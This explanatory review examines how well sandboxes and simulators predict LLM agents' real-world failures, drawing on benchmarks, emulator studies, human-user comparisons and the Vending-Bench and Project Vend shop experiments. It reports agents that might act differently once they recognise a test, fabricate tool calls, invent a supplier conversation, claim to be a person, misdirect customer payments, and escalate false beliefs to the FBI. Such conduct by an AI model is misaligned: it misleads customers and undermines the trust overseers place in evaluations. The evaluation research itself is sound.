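A **tool emulator** uses a language model in place of a working shop. The model reads a description of the return tool, the agent's call and the earlier replies, then writes a plausible answer. It might confirm a refund of $54.04 or some other amount, because no program calculates the price from an order. An emulator can also stand in for a tool that nobody has built. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends emulation for risky actions, such as deleting records or transferring money, before an agent gets access to real tools. A fixed set of tools, by contrast,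 can rule out ordinary requests. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) discarded "Show me the refund status for all my returned orders" because none of its tools could filter orders that way.

Some sandboxes combine these methods. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to build simulated tools that record what the agent has changed, expand the scenarios, play a user who pressures the agent, and serve as the main judge, so the same error could enter the test at four points. They checked the verdicts with three other models and human reviewers, which guards against errors in judging but not against unrealistic tools.

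A mock service resembles a low-fidelity robot simulator, and a tool emulator resembles the world models that generate video of what a robot would see next. A container is more like the track test with the dummy pedestrian, which put a real car in a staged situation.

### Where the sandbox and the field can differ

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that agent researchers are rediscovering a problem for which roboticists already have methods. They define the gap for a system π as

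G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψₛ and ψᵣ are the same score, such as the success rate, in simulation and in reality. Like the SRCC and the MMRV, G compares averages and does not show which individual cases the simulation gets wrong.

Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four parts of a system's interaction with its surroundings: what the system observes, which actions it can take, how the world changes after an action (the transition) and how the result is scored (the reward). The first three columns of this table summarise their comparison, and the last gives this report's own judgement.

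| Part | Robot | LLM agent | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy, partial or delayed sensor readings | Typos, rephrased requests, other languages | Partial |
| Action | Motors that respond late or imprecisely | Several tools with similar or identical names | Mostly an analogy |
| Transition | Wrong friction, mass or other physics | Timeouts and incomplete replies | Close |
| Reward | A score that leaves out part of the real goal | A score that ignores cost and delay | Close |

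Liu and colleagues' example for observation is an experiment in which GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when requests were in Chinese instead of English. Models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered Chinese values where the tool expected English. Roboticists struggle to reproduce real sensor noise, but an agent's developer can reproduce this condition by writing test requests in Chinese. If testing misses these errors, the main reason is therefore a narrow choice of tests, like Naïo's single flat field, rather than a lack of realism.

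The comparison is weaker for actions, because a motor may turn less than the software commanded, while a tool receives the agent's call as written. Choosing between two tools with the same name is more like picking the right object from a cluttered table than like a motor falling short of its command. Liu and colleagues also compare tool choice to picking an object from a cluttered table.

An LLM agent's sandbox and a robot simulator are most alike in their transitions, meaning how the environment responds to an action, because the real world responds differently from both. For example, if a refund call times out, the agent doesn't know whether the money was sent, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice. But an online service can change overnight, while the physics of a warehouse floor stays much the same.

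The reward gap corresponds to an incomplete test oracle. The τ-bench checker that ignores a missing "yes" is an example.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Liu and colleagues' paper, tested how sensitive agents are to disturbances in each part. It ran 21 models on 199 short tool-calling tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, each taken from a real bug report or a published study. On average, accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points for observation disturbances, 10 to 20 for action, about 30 for transition and about 40 for reward.

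These drops do not measure the gap between sandbox and field, because all the runs took place in a sandbox. The transition tests also forced an error on the first tool call every time, far more often than a working service would fail. The ranking also depends on how the disturbances are labeled. The "reward" disturbances were misleading tool names and descriptions, which the agent reads, so they could equally count as observation disturbances, which would make the observation drop much larger than 5 points.

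Zhou and colleagues also tried domain randomisation, a robotics method that trains a system under many varied conditions so that real ones are less likely to be unfamiliar. They trained a small model on disturbed tasks, which shrank the accuracy drop caused by transition errors by about 27%, even though the training included no such errors. This suggests that the method can help agents, at least in the sandbox.

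### Reasons to expect the robot results to carry over

Liu and colleagues base their case on the four-part structure that robots and agents share. The two arguments below are inferences from how agents and sandboxes work, and nobody has yet confirmed that they hold in general.

A sandbox can reveal many agent failures without being realistic. Yao and colleagues examined 40 retail tasks that GPT-4o had failed. They blamed 4 on errors in the simulated user's instructions and 36 on the agent. In 55% of those 36, the agent gave a tool or the customer wrong information. In another 25% it made a wrong decision, and in 19% it completed only part of a request. For example, one customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat. The agent exchanged one item first, and the shop's rule then blocked the other exchange. A crude mock of the shop is enough to reveal that mistake, just as crude physics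 was enough to reveal the ArduPilot arming bug.

Newer models still fail some tasks in such tests. In the retail part of *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese test of the same type, seven models completed between 36% and 85% of the tasks, though the simulated user caused some of the failures.

The weakness of this argument is that its evidence comes from a mock shop. A mock shop without timeouts or messy records will produce mostly reasoning errors, even if agents in real shops usually fail for other reasons. A developer could test the argument by replaying real customers' failed requests in a mock. If most of the failures don't recur, the argument is wrong.

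**Developers can copy much software exactly.** No simulator exactly reproduces the friction of a real floor, but a container can run the same version of a program as customers use. An agent should then fail the same tasks about as often in the container as on the live service. If its results differ even when the version and the data are identical, copying the software exactly is not enough to predict failures in the field.

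Even copying software is hard in practice. *BenchMeUp* (2026) describes agents that build test environments from scripts. In 108 of 198 environments, a step that had worked in the agent's own container failed in a fresh one, most often because it relied on something the agent had installed or left behind. Parts of a copy can also stop working over time. *WebDART* (2025) left out WebArena's map tasks because the map service was no longer accessible. Developers can also copy only software that they own or that is openly available, which rules out Gmail and Shopify.

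### Reasons to expect them not to

**An LLM agent's fault often appears only some of the time.** The arming bug appears every time someone sends the same four commands, and a developer can remove it from the code. An agent that sometimes acts without the customer's "yes" has no faulty line of code to remove, and it may do this in only one conversation in a thousand. At that rate, running each of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks once would have only an 11% chance (1 − 0.999¹¹⁵) of revealing the fault.

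Yao and colleagues measured consistency as the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. For a task with c successes in n attempts, they estimated this chance as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. They averaged the estimates over all tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at retail tasks, but its chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts at the same task was below 25%.

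If every task had the same 61% chance of success, all eight attempts would succeed 0.61⁸ = 2% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, which means that GPT-4o almost always passed some tasks and rarely passed others. Its failures were more repeatable than chance would make them, which weakens the contrast with ordinary bugs.

The contrast is also weaker for robots with learned policies, because they have behavioral tendencies too. Studies of those robots are probably a better guide to agents than studies of navigation bugs, and suggest that a sandbox could rank two agents correctly but still get their failure rates wrong. This objection would be much weaker if failure rates in the sandbox matched those after release.

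Some researchers argue that a sandbox cannot reproduce real users or the internet. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, call real environments inherently irreproducible and find that researchers have studied the correctness of artificial environments much more than their fidelity. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes two problems with simulated users. They may behave differently from people, and the automatic score may differ from a person's judgment of the result.

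Yao and colleagues reply that some flaws in simulated users are realistic, since real customers also make mistakes and do not know the shop's rules. The Oz study also weakens the objection, because its virtual fields exposed the robot's worst fault without being copies of real ones. If the objection is right, an agent will fail different tasks when people replace the simulated users. If the same tasks fail either way, the simulated users are good enough for finding faults, even if they do not sound like people.

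**The agent may recognise the test.** Oz's control software processed simulated laser readings the same way as real ones. A language model could notice that every customer in the τ-bench shop has an email address ending in "example.com", and behave more carefully than with real customers. The robots in the earlier studies could not recognise a test in this way, and Liu and colleagues do not discuss the possibility. If recognising the test affects an agent's behaviour, removing such clues should change how often it misbehaves.

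## How often does a sandbox report agent failures that are not real?

A sandbox can report a spurious agent failure because a simulated tool gave a reply that the real tool would not give, or because the checker rejected a correct result. In one study, reviewers judged about 31% of the failures found with an early tool emulator to be spurious. In another, the figure was about 15% for failures recorded on five later benchmarks. Reviewers in both studies worked from records of the test runs, and nobody repeated the failed tasks in real use to check their judgments.

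### An emulator that looks for trouble

The early measurement comes from ToolEmu, a test framework that Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has 144 test cases and 36 sets of emulated tools, including a bank, a smart lock and a hospital records system. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, used it to study whether agents stop when they are unsure. One of their examples is a user who asks an agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery. In ToolEmu, such a test would run like this:

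1. The test case supplies the user's request, which is harmless but vague. It also lists what the request leaves out and which actions would be risky.
2. The agent calls a tool, perhaps to look up Alice Smith among the lock's registered guests.
3. The emulator writes the tool's reply. In its adversarial mode, it uses the list of risks to invent a situation in which the agent is likely to go wrong. It could, for instance, return two guests with the same name.
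4. The agent acts on the reply, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until it stops.
5. A language model acting as safety judge reads the whole record and scores how risky the agent's actions were. A separate judge scores how helpful they were.

Human reviewers then voted on whether each failure the judge reported would be valid in the real world, meaning that a real tool could have given the replies the agent received and that the agent's response to them was dangerous. The reviewers accepted 68.8% of the reported failures, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026).

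If the reviewers were right, the remaining 31.2% of reported failures were not real. This differs from the false positive rate, which is the share of safe runs that the judge wrongly failed. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. If the reviewers' verdicts applied equally to that agent, about 16% of cases (0.239 × 0.688) would include a failure they found credible. This estimate doesn't predict how often the agent would fail in real use, because ToolEmu combines vague requests with an emulator that can create situations designed to make the agent fail.

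*AgentGuard* (2025) objects that ToolEmu used a human vote as ground truth instead of real-world execution, and that some of its tools do not exist. The objection is fair, because reviewers can accept a plausible reply that no real bank would send, or reject an odd one that real banks do send. A tool that doesn't exist has no field results to compare with. The 68.8% figure also applies only to one combination of emulator, judge and agents. Bonagiri and colleagues used a different model as the judge, which can change which runs count as failures.

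### Simulated tools beside working ones

Two later studies compared simulated tools with working ones on the same tasks. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined fabrication, in which an agent claims to have used a tool that it never called. Over 320 paired tasks, the fabrication rates with simulated and real tools differed by only 2.2 percentage points. The results disagreed in 33 pairs. In 23 of those, the model's decisions about calling a tool differed before any tool returned a result, and only one pair differed because of how the tool ran.

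A fabricated result involves no tool reply, so an inaccurate reply cannot directly cause it. The study was a small pilot with four OpenAI models, and GPT-4.1 did show a difference of 8.8 points.

Simulated replies matter more when a judge uses them to decide whether a task succeeded. In *Gecko*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge GPT-4o's solutions to a set of multi-step tasks, once with replies from the benchmark's working tools and once with simulated replies. The benchmark's official checker had already labelled each solution a success or a failure. The judge wrongly failed 3.3% of the successful solutions when given the working tools' replies and 8.7% when given simulated replies. It correctly failed 87.5% of the unsuccessful solutions both times. The working tools were the benchmark's own programs, so the comparison doesn't extend to live services.

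The share of reported failures that are not real depends on how good the agent is. GPT-4o solved 61% of these multi-step tasks. In 100 runs with simulated tools, the judge would wrongly fail about 5 of the 61 successful runs and correctly fail about 34 of the 39 unsuccessful runs. About 5 of its 39 reported failures would therefore not be real. The table repeats the calculation for a better agent, assuming the judge's error rates stay the same.

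| Agent's true success rate | Spurious share with working tools | Spurious share with simulated tools |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 6% | 13% |
| 95% | 42% | 65% |

A sandbox that raised few false alarms about a weak agent can therefore raise mostly false alarms about a strong one, even if the sandbox has not changed. The share of reported failures that were false in 2023 is a poor guide to the share in the same sandbox today.

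### Can a language model predict what a tool will do?

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui et al., 2026) tested the emulators themselves. It used 400 tool calls from 167 small artificial services, such as a fund manager's records or a phone login system. For each call, a program ran the real code and recorded the tool's reply and the service's data after the call. A language model then received the code, the call and the data from before the call, and had to predict the reply and the resulting data exactly.

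Seven leading models almost always recognised when a call would change nothing. When a call did change the data, they predicted the new state correctly in only 10% to 23% of cases. Turning on their reasoning modes raised this to between 19% and 25%. A larger set, with 100 calls for each number of changes, shows how many changes it takes for accuracy to drop sharply.

| Changes to the data | Correct new state, range over seven models | Correct reply, range over seven models |
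|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 57–69% |
| 1 | 53–81% | 27–95% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 33–93% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 27–87% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 11–89% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 23–56% |

The partial recovery at seven changes probably comes from calls that repeat one simple change, such as blocking consecutive dates in a calendar, which is easier than making fewer but unrelated changes.

Exact matching makes the models look worse than they would in most agent tests, partly because some replies had the right message in the wrong format. Some wrong predictions also involved a value that no model could work out from the code, such as the current time, but these made up only 23% to 28% of the errors on calls with three or more changes.

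Some of the errors would directly cause spurious failures. In one case, the call was to add three valid wildlife observations to a database. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75. The real code accepted all three observations. An agent that made this call in an emulated sandbox would receive an error even though the call was correct, and a judge might blame the agent for the missing records.

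Other errors are harder to notice because the agent gets a fully correct reply while the emulator's data no longer match what the tool would have stored. For four of the models, at least half of the wrong states after three or more changes were of this kind. A checker that read those data could fail a correct run or pass an incorrect one.

Liu and colleagues did not run agents against these emulators and count false alarms, so their accuracy figures cannot be used to work out what share of reported failures are not real. Their models also had an advantage over many emulators, which work from a description of the tool and have to remember earlier changes. Each prediction started from correct data, so errors could not build up over a conversation.

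Checking an emulator only by reading its replies can miss these problems. *SynthTools* (2025) relied mainly on a language model to assess thousands of simulated replies, with a smaller manual check. *MCP-Persona* (2026) instead compared simulated tools with the real ones from Lark, a workplace app, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. A simulator built only from the documentation returned generic errors where the real server returned specific codes, so an agent that could recover from the real error may fail in the simulation. Adding records of how the real tools behaved roughly tripled the similarity between simulated and real replies.

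### Tests that reject correct code

A sandbox with no simulated tools can still report false failures if its checker is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write its own fix. It succeeds if the resulting code passes hidden tests, most of which the project's developers wrote to check their own fix.

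OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, published an audit of 138 of these problems in February 2026. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that the problem did not specify. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct repair that used another name failed.
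- In 26, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One problem described a single defect in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others that the original developers had repaired at the same time.
- The other 7 had various problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that OpenAI audited, which were those its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so these problems are more likely than the rest to have such tests. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the full 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. The tests for those 362 accept at least the solutions that o3 found, but they could still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones.

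The 59.4% figure is the share of audited problems that were flawed, not the share of failed attempts that were spurious. A wrong repair to a flawed problem is still a real failure. But a strong model's remaining failures could be misleading, because most of them could be on flawed problems. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failed problems, and up to 82 of those could have been flawed.

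The actual number was probably lower, because models passed some flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, so a competent programmer who had not seen the answer would have failed. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

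OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of all 731). Human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages are shares of the whole public set. They could be too low, because the detailed reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

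Here, too, a broken task does not always produce a failure. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, and fail only 144. The agents judged 200 tasks broken, so the models must have passed at least 56 of those. By the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, they must have passed at least 105. Some of those passes may be undeserved, since one category of broken task has tests that check too little and accept incomplete repairs. This was the label the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

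### Reviewing failed runs one at a time

Faulty checkers are also common outside programming. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in their tasks and seven had flaws in how they evaluated results.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct recent count of spurious failures. The researchers reviewed the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots in 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled every run. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed.

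| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Checker rejected a correct result | Task was broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena (copied websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 |

Of the 150 reported failures, 23 (15.3%) were not real, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22%. Another 5 remained unclear. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the checker still marked the run as a failure. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

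Whether some of the AssistantBench failures count as real depends on the definition. In one failure, one search engine returned an error and another blocked the agent with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Dong and colleagues call such a task broken, which is reasonable when measuring the agent's skill. But a customer whose agent ran into the same obstacles would still not get an answer. Counting all five broken AssistantBench tasks as real failures would lower the spurious share to 12%.

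The result also depends on the reviewers. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one language model to 20.2% for one group of people. Without the screenshots, both models found fewer checker errors: one found 8 instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. A developer who keeps only text logs would therefore mistake some of the checker's errors for the agent's. The review included no runs that had passed, so it doesn't measure how often the checker passed runs that should have failed.

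### Simulator errors and checker errors

Most of these causes have a counterpart in robot tests. An emulator that rejects a valid latitude simulates the world's response incorrectly, as the Oz simulator did when it left out motor braking. The virtual machine without a battery is a defect in the test set-up, as were the scripts that made Oz appear to stop late. ToolEmu's invented crises resemble the corrupted camera images in the Donkey Car study, because in both cases the reaction may be genuine even if the situation would never arise.

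Checkers go wrong in similar ways. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists the common defects in scripts that evaluate agents, including wrong tolerances, incomplete coverage and no allowance for random variation. The 2.5-metre pedestrian limit in the car study was arguably a wrong tolerance.

Checker errors probably cause a larger share of false failures for agents than for robots, because programming tests run real software, which removes most simulator errors but not checker errors. Checker errors are also harder to spot in agent tests. The Oz researchers applied the same five checks to all 400 runs, so a bad check would have produced many strange failures at once. Each SWE-bench problem has its own tests, so a faulty test affects only that problem, which is easy to mistake for a difficult one.

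## What do simulated devices, users and businesses miss?

A sandbox can also pass an agent that would fail in real use, and the error shows up only when someone repeats the task with real devices or people. In one smart home, a simulator passed light-switching trials, 17.5% of which failed a camera check made moments after the command. In customer service, agents usually succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. One simulated shop had no customers who could talk, but conversations with customers led to many of the mistakes in a similar real shop.

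### Lights that had not gone out yet

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran matching scenarios in SimuHome, a simulator for testing smart-home agents, and in a real home. In each trial, a program sent a command such as "turn off", waited a set time and checked the result. The home's software can report a device's state incorrectly, so a camera pointed at the light provided an independent check.

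The researchers tested the camera first. They counted a session only if the camera's images differed in brightness between "on" and "off" by at least 20 times their normal variation. Two early sessions failed checks like this, one at dusk and one at midday.

SimuHome passed all 240 trials with single lights. In the real home, the number of failures depended on which of four definitions of success the researchers used.

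| Notion of success | What it requires | Failures in the real home (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The software already shows the new state when the command returns | 240 |
| Reported state | The software shows the new state after the set delay | 20 |
| Observable effect | The camera shows the new state after the set delay | 42 |
| Settled outcome | The light ends up in the right state | 0 |

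The camera caught failures in 42 of the 240 trials that the simulator had passed, so the false clearance rate for observable effect is 17.5%. These failures occurred only when the command was to turn a light off and the delay was at most 0.25 seconds. The light ended up in the right state in all 240 trials.

The 17.5% depends on the delays the researchers chose, so it does not predict how often a home agent will fail. In a pilot, the camera showed the light still on in all five trials that checked an "off" command after 0.1 seconds, yet all 30 trials in that part of the pilot passed once the light had settled. The false clearance rate would be near 100% in a test made up only of such early checks and near zero in one made up of late checks.

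A quarter-second delay rarely matters for a lamp, and Zhan and colleagues chose lights because failures there are harmless. But an agent that checks at once may find the old state and act on it, for example by sending the command again. Some errors in the same home lasted much longer. After someone switched on a television by other means, the software still listed it as off, for about 160 seconds or more in the two best-recorded cases. A door sensor also recorded 85 changes instead of 40 when someone opened and closed the door 20 times.

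In the 240 trials, the program followed a fixed plan and used no language model. An agent running on DeepSeek-R1 then did another 32 trials. The simulator passed all 32, but the camera check failed 12, again only for "off" commands.

A second agent, which ran on the small model gpt-oss-20b, carried out the planned action in only 23 of 32 trials. It did something else in 6 and nothing in 3. Robot tests rarely have this problem. A paired test works only if the agent does the same thing in both runs, so the researchers could not calculate a false clearance rate for this agent. In simulation, replacing the model and the service that ran it raised the share of matching actions to 100%.

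### Clear, abstain or escalate

Zhan and colleagues want developers to use such measurements to decide what to do with a simulated pass. Their rule has three outcomes, and it applies separately to each notion of success and each delay:

- **Clear** the pass if the evidence from the real home supports it. The settled outcome of the lights would qualify.
- **Abstain** if the evidence is missing or unreliable, for example because the camera cannot tell "on" from "off".
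- **Escalate** if passes of this kind have failed in the real home, as they did when the camera checked lights soon after an "off" command.

The researchers also tried to predict which passes would fail on equipment they had not yet measured. They grouped earlier trials into classes by how success was defined, the direction of the command and the devices involved. For a class with k failures among n passes, they estimated the risk as (k + ½)/(n + 1). If all 5 passes failed, the estimate is 92%, and if none did, it is 8%. The added constants keep the estimate from being exactly 0% or 100% after only a few trials.

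They fixed these estimates in advance and tested them on a door sensor that controlled a lamp. They graded the estimates by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast risk and the result (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass). Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25.

| Basis of the forecast | First 36 trials | Next 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
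| Past failure rate for the same devices and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Past delays of each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| SimVerity's classes | 0.111 | 0.088 |

Trusting every pass was the worst policy both times. SimVerity beat the forecast based on devices and delay in all 11 test sessions, but that forecast ignored which definition of success applied, even though settled outcomes never failed. Forecasting from each device's record of past delays did much better than SimVerity in the later trials, when the researchers controlled the daylight with curtains. Those 96 trials also provide less information than 96 independent trials would, because six of the eight sessions produced identical results.

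The held-out test also tried to predict passes from the home's real software connected to virtual devices, rather than passes from the simulator. It therefore shows that a developer can predict some of the failures that real devices add, but not that the same method would catch SimuHome's false passes on new equipment.

Adding a second simulator, S5-HES, caught none of the failures that SimuHome missed, because the two agreed on every case both could judge. Requiring a trial to pass in both simulators lowered the false clearance rate from 18.75% (30 of 160) to 17.5% (21 of 120), but only because S5-HES cannot represent delays as short as 0.05 seconds, which excluded the 40 trials with those delays. In the car studies, filtering by agreement between simulators also could not catch failures that every simulator missed.

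The rate also does not apply to other homes. Zhan and colleagues ran 200 more trials of the basic test in an office and a second home, and found no false clearances in the reported or settled state. The software there changes a device's reported state only after the device confirms the command. The cameras were too slow to time events within a second, so the rule required the researchers to give no verdict on the check that had produced the 42 failures.

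### People in place of simulated customers

Two studies replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench, the mock shop and airline described earlier, with people who acted out the same instructions. The agent, the tools and the checker stayed the same, so any difference came from the customers. In both studies, the agent did better overall with simulated customers.

| | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* | Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation* |
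|---|---|---|
| People | 451 adults in the US | Nine groups in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, most of about 40 people |
| Tasks | 165 (retail and airline) | 18 (retail) |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulated customers | Up to 77.8%, depending on the model that played the customer | 50.0% |

The first of these studies tested 31 models in the role of the customer. With most general-purpose models, the agent succeeded more often than it did with people, by as much as 14 percentage points. With four models that developers had trained to imitate users or sound human, it succeeded less often than with people, at rates below 63.6%. The researchers attribute these lower rates to the models' trouble following the instructions, not to greater realism.

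Simulated customers are easier to serve because they write long, polite messages and give the agent what it needs early. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15% of messages from people. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% from people. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier and the agent asks for a name and postcode. One person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", later could not say which order it was, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences, mentioned without being asked that it had no order number, and finished in three turns.

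People also reacted differently from simulated users when the agent made a mistake. In an airline task, a participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and suggested something else for the agent to do. The evidence across all the conversations is weaker, because the researchers counted emotional and accusing words in every message, whether or not it followed an error.

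Instructing GPT-5-mini to act more like a person, by revealing information gradually, expressing doubt and showing frustration, did not fix the problem. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Its success rates also moved further from the human ones.

For forecasting success rates, though, the best simulated customers were nearly as good as a second group of people. The researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each band. Results with GPT-4o as the customer differed from the human results by an average of 10 percentage points, while separate groups of people differed from one another by 8. Results with GPT-5.1, a newer model, differed by 17 points, so a more capable model does not guarantee a better match.

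### Which customers, and whose mistakes

Seshadri and colleagues found that the gap between simulated and real success rates depends on who the customer is. The agent succeeded in 50.0% of tasks with simulated customers and 50.6% with white participants who spoke Standard American English, but only 39.4% with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulation therefore overestimated success with the second group by almost 11 points. Differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

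The choice of model for the simulated customer mattered almost as much. Across all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o completed 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones. The agent failed all five simulated attempts at each of the three hardest tasks, but succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with US participants. Part of that difference is probably chance, because an agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 0.8⁵ = 33% probability of failing it five times in a row. A small change to the simulated customer's instructions also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different level of difficulty, which suggests that the levels are unstable. The overestimate is harder to attribute to chance, since success fell from 60% with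 simulated customers to 39% with people, but it is based on only three tasks.

The clearest difference was in the causes of failure. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind.

| Main cause of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 | 11 |
| Customer | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

A developer who read only the simulated failures would mostly try to make the agent carry out requests more accurately. The conversations with people suggest that the agent also needs to handle customers who misunderstand, leave things out or make only half of the changes they intended.

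Participants in both studies followed a script, so they are imperfect stand-ins for real customers. Someone returning their own air purifier knows which one it is and does not have to read a paragraph of instructions, so some of the 28 customer errors may come from the role play. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* has a bias in the other direction, because it used a language model to screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the role well. Real customers are not screened, so the true gap could be larger than 14 points.

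The human ratings in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* also cast doubt on the automatic checker. Participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the checker marked as failures. If they were right, most of the reported failures were spurious, whereas Dong and colleagues found that 15% were spurious on other benchmarks. But participants may have missed some real failures, because a customer can be happy with an exchange that broke the shop's rules or changed the wrong record. They also rated 33% of the passed conversations as unsuccessful or only partly successful, including some in which the agent had correctly refused a request.

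### A simulated shop and a real one

Customer-service conversations last a few minutes, while a business has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, tests how agents handle this by having them run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers.

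The program uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy, so they can buy less but cannot complain, bargain or lie. For each product, GPT-4o sets a normal price, normal daily sales and a sensitivity to price. Suppose a drink normally sells 10 cans a day at $2, and each 1% increase in price cuts sales by 1.5%. At $2.40, which is 20% more, sales would fall by 30% to 7 cans. The program then adjusts for the day of the week, the weather and the choice of products, and adds some random variation.

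Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the nine models tested, ending its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. Its results varied widely, and in one run it sold nothing. Failures usually began when the agent tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. When it received an error, it took the wrong actions instead of waiting until later that day. In one run, Claude declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

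Andon Labs and Anthropic then put an agent in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small fridge and some baskets. *Project Vend* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025 and lost money. Customers messaged the agent on Slack, and Andon Labs staff stocked the shop.

| Failure | Simulated shop | Real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on false beliefs about the business | Treated orders as delivered, then emailed the FBI | Invented a talk with a supplier's employee, later claimed to be a person in a blazer and emailed security |
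| Prices too low | GPT-4o mini sold more than a human player but earned little | Sold metal cubes for less than they had cost |
| Ceasing to trade | Happened in some runs of even the best models | Not reported |
| Giving in to customers | Could not happen | Handed out discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube |
| Misdirecting customers' payments | Could not happen | Told customers to pay into an account that did not exist |

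The simulation exposed the first kind of failure, in which an agent loses track of the facts and escalates the problem to outsiders. It could not expose the last two because they require a customer who talks, and the simulation left out conversation, much as the Oz simulator left out friction. More runs or better demand figures would not have exposed them.

The money invites a simple comparison. The business news site PYMNTS made it in the headline *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. But the two tests differed in too many ways to blame the simulation for the difference:

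- The published simulation results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the shop used Claude Sonnet 3.7.
- The simulation gave each model five runs, and the real shop was a single run. In two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs, the simulated business also failed to grow.
- The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom deliberately tried to make the agent misbehave. Ordinary office workers might have asked for fewer discounts and no tungsten.
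- The real shop was partly simulated as well. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the email tool could not send real emails.

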